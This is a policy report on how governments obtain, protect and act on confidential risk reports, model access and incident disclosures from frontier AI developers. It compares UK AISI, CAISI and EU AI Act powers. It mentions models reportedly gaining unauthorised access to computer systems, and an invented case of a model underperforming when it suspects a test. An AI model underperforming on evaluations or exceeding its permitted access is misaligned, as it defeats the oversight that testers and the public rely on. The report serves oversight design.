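# Government capacity to use confidential disclosures from AI developers

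## What developers tell governments in confidence, and what it takes to use it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, give governments information that the public does not see. A developer knows how its model behaves before anyone adds safeguards, what went wrong in tests, and how well it protects the files that contain the model. Outsiders can observe little of this. Britain and the United States set up public bodies in 2023 to learn some of it, the European Union followed in January 2024, and California has since made reporting a legal requirement.

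A confidential disclosure is information or model access that a developer gives a public body on terms that keep it from the public. Some disclosures are voluntary and others are required by law. Receiving a disclosure is easier than using it. A government can hold a document that describes a serious danger and still do nothing, because nobody with the right clearance opened it or because the person who understood it had no one to report it to.

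### Five kinds of disclosure

Pre-deployment testing gives officials access to an unreleased model so they can run their own experiments instead of reading about the developer's. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a September 2026 news report, a British government spokesperson said that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

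A risk report describes how much danger a developer's models pose and what the developer does to contain it. Anthropic issued one in February 2026 under version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The public copy runs to more than a hundred pages, with a redaction notice in place of one appendix. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a fuller version for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, including five passages that the public copy omits. METR is a private reviewer, so its access shows that Anthropic will let some outsiders read the fuller text, but not that any government has read it.

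A developer may also use a new model inside the company, to write code or run research, well before selling it, and the model can do harm there that no customer ever sees. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers this internal use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The bill's digest, on CalMatters' legislative site, adds that the office must set up a confidential channel for these summaries and that they are exempt from the state's public records law. Because the filings are confidential, this example is limited to the duty and the channel.

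Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its models. The company writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the company. More seriously, Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. In a September letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pressed the company on whether it had disclosed the events to any government body.

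Security details concern the defences around a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the architecture of its safeguards, lists of known vulnerabilities, internal reports, and the detailed rules on which requests its models should refuse. Government testers also saw live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and worked with versions of the model that ranged from fully protected to unprotected. One weakness they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch only that flaw. Anthropic has an interest in praising the partnership, but its account is specific about what it shared.

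### Why the material stays private

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some text from a pilot risk report because it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The first reason is easy to accept, because an exact description of what gets past a filter also tells people how to get past it. The second depends on how the company weighs its own interests against the public's, and nobody can check that judgment without the redacted text. Anthropic did ask METR and an internal review team, which both had the full version, to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

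Governments also have their own reasons for confidentiality. The British trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute keeps the details of its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. The institute planned to publish selected results and to restrict whatever was proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. In California, SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they transmit reports, even to the governor or the federal government.

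The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 left out one incident entirely. Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review the report and published the result, which ranked the missing incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their makers intend. The review also argued that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version, and Anthropic called the criticism fair. When evidence is kept from the public, academics, journalists and rival companies cannot catch the errors in it. The officials who read it become one of the few checks left outside the company, so it matters whether they can interpret it properly.

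### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, usually without power to compel or punish developers. A regulator is a public body with statutory power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Both may read the same document, but a regulator can usually do more when a developer refuses to send it, or sends it and ignores the reply.

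The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, on an undated page that still lists its previous department.

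The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name since autumn 2026 has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to NIST's page of that title, it is responsible for voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It had $10 million a year for this work in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

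The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as the only body with authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR, the Office can use its investigative and enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

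The weakness of the institute model showed in September 2026, when Anthropic, which had described such deep access a year earlier, kept its latest model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. UK AISI could not order Anthropic to submit the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still uncover problems, but the institute misses the period in which the developer can change its safeguards before launch. The government does listen to the institute. On 30 November, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had cited to a parliamentary committee a letter in which the institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. But in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government's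 account of his appearance, he only asks the companies to be transparent and offers the institute's help with evaluating their models.

There is still a reasonable case for leaving an institute without powers. An engineer who admits a flaw to a research partner gets help with it, whereas the same admission to a regulator may be used later in a penalty case. Voluntary bodies may therefore hear more from developers, but only from those willing to talk. A regulator can require a company to hand over documents but may lack staff who can judge their quality.

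### Absorptive capacity

Such a regulator would lack what management research calls absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined this as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited psychological research, including an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cited industry studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of research from elsewhere.

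They also held that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities. A specialist at the boundary, whom they call a gatekeeper, can translate technical material for colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to follow the translation. When a technology changes fast and nobody can predict which office new information will concern, relying on a single gatekeeper is a poor way to bring that information in. Capacity is also cumulative, so an organisation that neglects a field early may be unable to build the skill later. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* started from a similar premise, that governments need sophisticated technical expertise of their own to act responsibly on advanced AI.

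Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, and their tests concern spending on research, so applying the idea to a ministry is an analogy. It holds up fairly well if one puts public decisions in the place of commercial ends. One thing is missing from it. The firm in their theory can draw on suppliers, buyers and published science, while a government has to obtain a secret and then keep it, which adds two requirements at the start. Recognising the value of the material then takes skilled staff and some way of sorting. Assimilating it takes independent checks, because the author of a risk report has an interest in its conclusion. In working order, a government needs:

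1. legal power to demand the material and to act on it;
2. protected intake, so that the material arrives and stays safe while the right people can read it;
3. skilled staff who can judge what they read;
4. triage, the sorting of reports by urgency and importance, so that scarce experts read the most important first;
5. independent checking of the developer's claims;
6. a route to a decision, from the specialist to someone with authority;
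7. continuity, so that knowledge and commitments outlast the people who obtained them.

Only the first item has a substitute. A developer's goodwill can replace a legal demand for as long as the goodwill lasts, as UK AISI's experience in September 2026 shows.

### One invented report, followed through all seven

In this invented example, a frontier developer called Corvane sends a government a 140-page risk report on a model that it will release in six weeks. The summary rates the danger that the model could help someone make a biological weapon as low, because the model answered 44% of a set of expert questions correctly, below Corvane's 50% threshold for concern. But a table on page 96 shows that in 40% of the test runs, the model's written reasoning mentioned that this was probably a test. The model scored 22% in those runs and 58% in the rest. If it does worse on purpose when it suspects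 a test, the 44% average understates its ability, which is already over the threshold. Corvane has withheld the appendix containing the full test records.

A government has to meet all seven requirements to act in time and make the result last. If it had a 90% chance of meeting each one, and failures were independent, it would have a 48% chance of meeting all seven (0.9^7).

Officials ask for the appendix. Corvane declines, citing trade secrets, and no statute requires it to comply. The government now knows that the rating is doubtful and that the answer is in the appendix, but it can only ask again.

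Suppose the law does cover the appendix. It arrives in a secure system that only officials with a security clearance may enter, and the two who have one are lawyers. The only officials who could interpret the appendix, a biologist and a machine-learning specialist, are still waiting for their clearances.

Even after the clearances are arranged, the report might go to a capable administrator who has never worked on model testing. She confirms that every required section is present, reads the word "low" in the summary and records the submission as complete. She may well have looked at the figures on page 96, but they mean little to a reader who does not know that models can behave differently when they detect a test.

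A specialist would notice that table, but he reads one document each working day in order of arrival, and thirty others, most of them routine updates, arrived before Corvane's report. Those take him six weeks, so he opens the report the day after the model goes on sale.

Even a specialist who reads it in the first week can only suspect a problem from the table, because the questions that prompt the model to mention tests may simply be harder. To check, someone has to ask the model the same questions in a setting that looks less like a test, which requires access to the unreleased model and the computers to run it. Without these, the specialist can only offer his reading of the table against that of Corvane, which knows the model better.

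Suppose he gets the access and the model now scores 57% on the full set. He writes this up, his director agrees, and the memo goes to a ministry where no official is responsible for deciding what to ask of a developer before a release. One office considers it a health matter, another considers it a national security matter, and the two agree to meet in week seven.

In the last version, a minister reads the memo in week four and calls the company. Corvane promises to release the model with its answers on dangerous biology blocked, and to report on the block every six months. After an election, the new government merges the unit into another department, and the specialist takes a job in industry. Corvane discloses in its first six-monthly report that it has lifted the block, but the official who receives the report has never heard of the promise.

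## Establishing the legal power to demand information and act on it

In the invented example, officials could only ask again when Corvane refused to send its appendix. UK AISI and CAISI can likewise only ask real developers for information. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand documents and model access, require changes to a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

| Body | Demand documents | Demand model access | Order a change or withdrawal | Fine | Publish |
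|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No | No | No | Selected results |
| CAISI | No | No | No | No | Only as far as the administration allows |
| European Commission | Yes (Article 91) | Yes, including source code (Article 92) | Yes (Article 93) | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Yes, but business secrets only if an overriding interest requires it |

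The last column needs explanation. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But NIST's page on CAISI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI may have published it before the ban began or after it ended, or the ban may never have covered foreign models.

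The European Commission must follow a procedure to decide what stays secret, whereas Anthropic made its redactions without one. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets its procedure for cases against model providers, forbids it to disclose business secrets obtained for them. But the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and may treat the material as not secret if the company fails to do so. If the Commission decides that a claim is wrong, or that an overriding interest favours disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then set a date for release, at least a week later.

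### Agreements that developers can leave

CAISI sees unreleased models because developers have agreed to show them. It announced its latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

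The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the agreements in general terms. CAISI may test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Officials from other agencies may take part, and the testing may happen in classified settings. The parties had renegotiated older partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan, so changing political priorities have already altered the terms once. The announcement mentions no deadline for handing over a model, no notice period for leaving an agreement and no penalty for withholding a model. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section of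 its website about these agreements in the month of the announcement, without explanation.

Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, which Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* describes only as governing testing and evaluation. In the same article, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, says government testing helps the company build public trust and stay ahead of cyberattacks and other criminal misuse. A developer will keep sending models while it values these benefits, but it can stop, as Anthropic did in Britain in September, if it no longer values them or wants to launch sooner than the testers can finish.

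In June 2026 the United States added a second voluntary channel, for models that are good at hacking. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 puts the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations given early access. The NSA's director sets the threshold and also decides which models cross it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

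The order's published terms protect developers more than they bind them. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that in May Trump rejected an earlier draft, which had a mandatory 90-day review, because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

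*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework by its August deadline, but that developers may still decline to take part. The accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

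### Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101

The AI Act gives most of its powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, whose AI Office does the daily work. The powers have applied since August 2026, but they cover models already on the market before August 2025 only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Act calls a model's developer its provider. It lists the powers in order of severity, from a letter requesting documents to a fine.

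The first power is to request information. *Article 91*, as published on the European Commission's website with amendments up to 27 July 2026, lets the Commission request the documents that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects to advise it, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

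Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, a model provider must answer the AI Office's requests for information. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, added Article 75a, which lets the Office also send "simple" requests that a company may ignore, although a company that chooses to answer risks a fine if it misleads the Office. Simple requests concern only certain AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. Summaries of the law can leave a reader unsure whether a company has to answer. An article on the legal site Mondaq, for example, first describes all of the Office's requests as legally binding, then explains that a company need not respond to a simple one.

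The amendments also let the AI Office enter a developer's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff about a chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 don't give it the same powers for the model that runs the chatbot.

Article 92 lets officials, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which has a representative from each member state. The Office may then evaluate a model only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating an EU-wide systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to the model, or through other technical means, including the source code.

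The procedural rules of July 2026 let the European Commission request much more than source code. It may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that define the model), the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. Its access may extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds so that the access is fast enough to be useful. It can also make the provider switch off logging, which would otherwise show the provider what the testers asked.

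If the Act applied to Corvane's model, the Commission could demand the missing appendix under Article 91. If the appendix did not settle the matter, the Commission could use Article 92 to repeat the questions in a setting less like a test, without Corvane watching.

Article 93 concerns what the provider must then do. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three measures that the Commission may request:

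1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which hold the duties that apply to general-purpose models in general;
2. measures to reduce a risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
3. restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Although the article uses the word "request", these are in practice orders, because a provider that does not comply can be fined. The first item does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission would therefore normally have to use the second item, which requires an evaluation first. A regulator that cannot carry out or commission a competent evaluation cannot use this power.

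Before using any of these three articles, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the provider. Under Article 92, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing and safeguards. Under Article 93, it can also end the case. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. If Corvane's promise to the minister had been a binding commitment, it would have been on record as a legal decision, and the Commission could have reopened the case under the procedural rules when Corvane broke it.

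As a last step, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure, and denying access to the model.

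Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information about AI systems and which Mondaq treats separately from the rules on models. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million at Christoph's rate and €600 million under Article 101. If the fine for refusing to hand over a damaging document were a third of the fine for the violation it revealed, some companies would refuse.

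Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can ask to read the file. After the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, even an invitation to a dialogue, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

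None of this could stop a release six weeks away. In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before proceedings begin. To impose them, the Commission must establish danger and also make a prima facie finding, meaning one based on an initial review of the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act.

### Asking and compelling

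One argument for voluntary access is that it can start sooner. An agreement needs only two willing parties, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could not compel model providers to comply until August 2026. Voluntary testers may also see models earlier. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers may also be more candid with a body that cannot fine them.

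But all of this depends on the developer's continued consent. Anthropic's treatment of UK AISI shows that a developer that has been open in the past may still withhold access later. CAISI's count of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it includes no figure for the models that developers chose not to submit. A company that submits its model and waits for the results may also lose time to a rival that does not, which gives the more careful company a reason to stop submitting.

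Compulsion removes that disadvantage, at least in law, because every provider has the same duty to answer. It also reaches companies that would never volunteer. Mondaq reports that many of the Commission's first formal requests, in August 2026, went to companies that had not taken part in informal talks. Companies still face different levels of scrutiny. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, while others, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones. That is defensible if signatories already send the same information unprompted, but it gives a company a reason to sign even if it intends to do only the minimum.

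The more serious objection to compulsion is that it produces answers only to the questions officials ask. An Article 91 request has to specify the information required. An official who has never heard that models can behave differently when tested will not ask for the test records, and the company's lawyers have no reason to suggest it, though a friendly engineer might. Fines for incomplete answers help only partly, because a complete answer can still leave out information that officials didn't request.

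In practice the two approaches overlap. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when they are not enough. It had held these dialogues for a year before the powers took effect, and most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice. So the prospect of fines did not stop developers from talking to the regulator, although outsiders cannot tell how candid they were.

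American testing is less voluntary than its legal terms suggest. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the order's review windows and trusted-partner scheme could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Developers also know that the government can act against them by other means. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. A company deciding whether to decline a voluntary test has to consider how the government might respond, and no published rule sets out what that response would be.

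The evidence does not yet show which approach gives governments more information. The EU's powers have applied only since August 2026, and Mondaq's account of the first requests describes model evaluations as a future step. Counting fines would be a poor way to compare the approaches. Christoph points out that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission sent requests and published preliminary findings.

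A comparison of UK AISI and CAISI suggests that funding and staffing affect what a government learns from access at least as much as the legal basis for that access. Both lack the legal power to demand information, but Transformer found that developers credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none in the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Developers choose what to put in those documents, so CAISI may have found flaws that they left out.

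On balance, a government is better off with a power it seldom uses than with none. The main drawback would be that developers become less candid, but so far there has been little sign of that in Europe. Britain's dealings with Anthropic already show the disadvantages of having no power.

### When power and expertise are apart

A regulator with power but too little expertise can make mistakes that no one notices, as the administrator did with Corvane's report. Christoph warns that the EU's framework could fail in this way, satisfying the law on paper without producing safety information that anyone can act on. He describes the AI Office's unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's amendments now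 require "adequate resources" for the Office, but they give no number and leave the budget procedure unchanged.

A lack of expertise also weakens the powers themselves. A "serious and substantiated concern" has to come from an evaluation, and a fine has to withstand challenge from the developer's experts and then review by the Court of Justice. Officials who doubt they could defend their findings will probably settle for vague commitments. They may instead restrict a safe model because they cannot tell a weak warning from a strong one. The Commission can hire independent experts under Article 92, but its own staff still have to decide what to ask them and recognise a poor answer.

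An institute with expertise but no power can usually tell that something is wrong, but others make the decision. Transformer's account of the American restrictions on Mythos and Fable closely fits this pattern. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The evaluations apparently had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders argued over the outcome, and nobody in the government or at the companies was legally required to listen to CAISI. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision, so having the expertise and the legal power in the same department did not ensure that the expertise was used.

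Personal influence can partly make up for this. UK AISI has no more authority over developers than CAISI has, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body. These ties make its findings more likely to reach someone who can act, but they give the government no new power over a developer that declines to cooperate.

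## Receiving confidential material and controlling who may read it

Whether a developer sends material by choice or under a legal order, the government needs a way to receive it that keeps it safe and still gets it to people who understand it. In the invented example, Corvane's appendix reached a system that only two lawyers could enter. Officials can avoid this if they settle who will read what before anything arrives. The details will differ between institutes, but an intake procedure needs six parts:

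1. A named contact. The developer knows which official receives the material, and who stands in when that person is away.
2. A secure channel. For a document, an encrypted upload may be enough. Developers rarely let a model's weights leave their own systems, so for a model the channel is usually remote access.
3. A record of receipt. An official logs what arrived, when, and in which version, so that an auditor can later establish what the government knew.
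4. A classification. An official decides how sensitive each part is, which determines who may open it.
5. A list of permitted readers. The list should include someone able to interpret each part, even if that person still needs a clearance.
6. Rules on retention and onward sharing. These set a date for deletion, the other bodies that may see the material, and whether the developer must agree first.

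In the United States, it is unclear even whom a developer should contact. NIST announced in May 2026 that the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact for testing. A month later, Executive Order 14409 created a second process. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists the NSA, the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff, as jointly responsible for that process's classified tests. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A developer with an urgent finding could reasonably send it to either CAISI or the agencies running the second process, and each might assume that the other was handling it.

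Classification causes more trouble, because a company's secret is not necessarily a state secret. The US government classifies information when its release could damage national security, and a reader then needs both a clearance and a reason to see it. A trade secret's owner may want it kept private, but that does not make it classified. Since 2010, the government has had a category for sensitive material below that level, called controlled unclassified information, which officials can read without a clearance if their work requires it. US rules also require officials to mark the classified portions of a document separately from the rest. An official in a hurry may well classify all 140 pages of Corvane's report even if only three paragraphs, on pathogens, needed it. If those paragraphs were marked separately, the table on page 96 could still go to a machine-learning specialist the same day.

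### The law that protects the material

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information supplied by someone outside the government. For decades, most courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future.

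The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money each grocery store received through the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required. A developer's unpublished risk report should easily meet this standard if the receiving office promises confidentiality in writing, so the intake procedure should include that promise. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, agencies may also withhold a record only if they foresee harm from releasing it or another law forbids its release. Lower courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds.

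Exemption 4 only allows an agency to withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. The federal appeals court in Washington reads the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, which leaves officials almost no discretion to publish. An official who is unsure whether the law authorises her to show a passage to another department is much safer keeping it to herself. An agreement in which the developer names the agencies that may read its material would remove most of that doubt.

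Reports of software weaknesses depend on another law, which expires unless Congress renews it. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share such reports. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for records of the government's AI programmes. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that GOLD EAGLE relies on liability protections in a 2015 law. The protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and the latest extension mentioned in the complaint ran to 30 September 2026. A senior official had conceded that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Company lawyers are unlikely to approve a disclosure if they cannot tell whether the protections will still exist next month.

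In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. They must request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Read strictly, the deletion rule would make it harder to compare a developer's new report with last year's. Article 78 does not prevent the Commission and national authorities from exchanging information and warnings, and it allows them to share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement is in place. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they could receive information this way.

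Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two relevant exemptions. Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, but officials can rely on it only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. EU law on access to documents has a similar balancing test for commercial interests. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such test, so an American requester cannot overcome it by showing a strong public interest in release.

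Section 41 and Exemption 4 protect information that a company supplied, but they apply less clearly to what officials discover themselves. If UK AISI finds a flaw in a model, it may have to rely on Section 43 or the national security exemption to withhold its write-up.

### Sharing inside government

The agency with access to a model often lacks the knowledge to test it for a particular danger. CAISI has the agreements with developers, while the Department of Energy's laboratories have the nuclear expertise. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is meant to bring them together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI's predecessor set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. The first members were the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland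 Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

When experts from these agencies join CAISI's own evaluations, they report back through the taskforce. This way, each agency doesn't have to negotiate with each developer, and a biologist and a machine-learning specialist can look at the same answers. In classified testing, evaluators can ask secret questions, but specialists without a clearance cannot take part, and most of a developer's engineers don't have one either. A tester might have to tell Corvane that its model gave a dangerous answer without revealing the answer or even the question, and Corvane would have to fix the problem without that information.

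It is hard to tell how well the taskforce works, because NIST gives its members and aims but no count of joint tests and no example of a finding that one agency passed to another. The Hindustan Times article also describes a White House national-security memo of June 2026 whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The terms of the separate process under Executive Order 14409 are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may show CAISI what it finds. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

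### Testing without revealing the questions or the model

A government testing a model wants to keep its test questions secret, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. Ordinary remote access protects the weights but sends the questions to the developer's computers in readable form.

CAISI began work on this problem in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets participants work together on data they keep secret from one another. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement. The two organizations will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, to run evaluations that keep the model, the data or the questions confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, and gives the example of measuring AI's effect on productivity rather than testing for dangerous abilities.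 The announcement contains no results, and CAISI did not take part in the main trials that others have published since.

Those trials used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the procedure. One party rents a machine with an enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running on it. Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software it expects. The developer then uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, each with the code it needs. Either may black out code that contains trade secrets, but the hidden parts may use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both have approved the visible code, the enclave runs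 the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version of this procedure in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was set up. But the model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the biology questions were also public. Trask and colleagues report that the sample was five rows of data. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on the procedure when no confidential material was involved.

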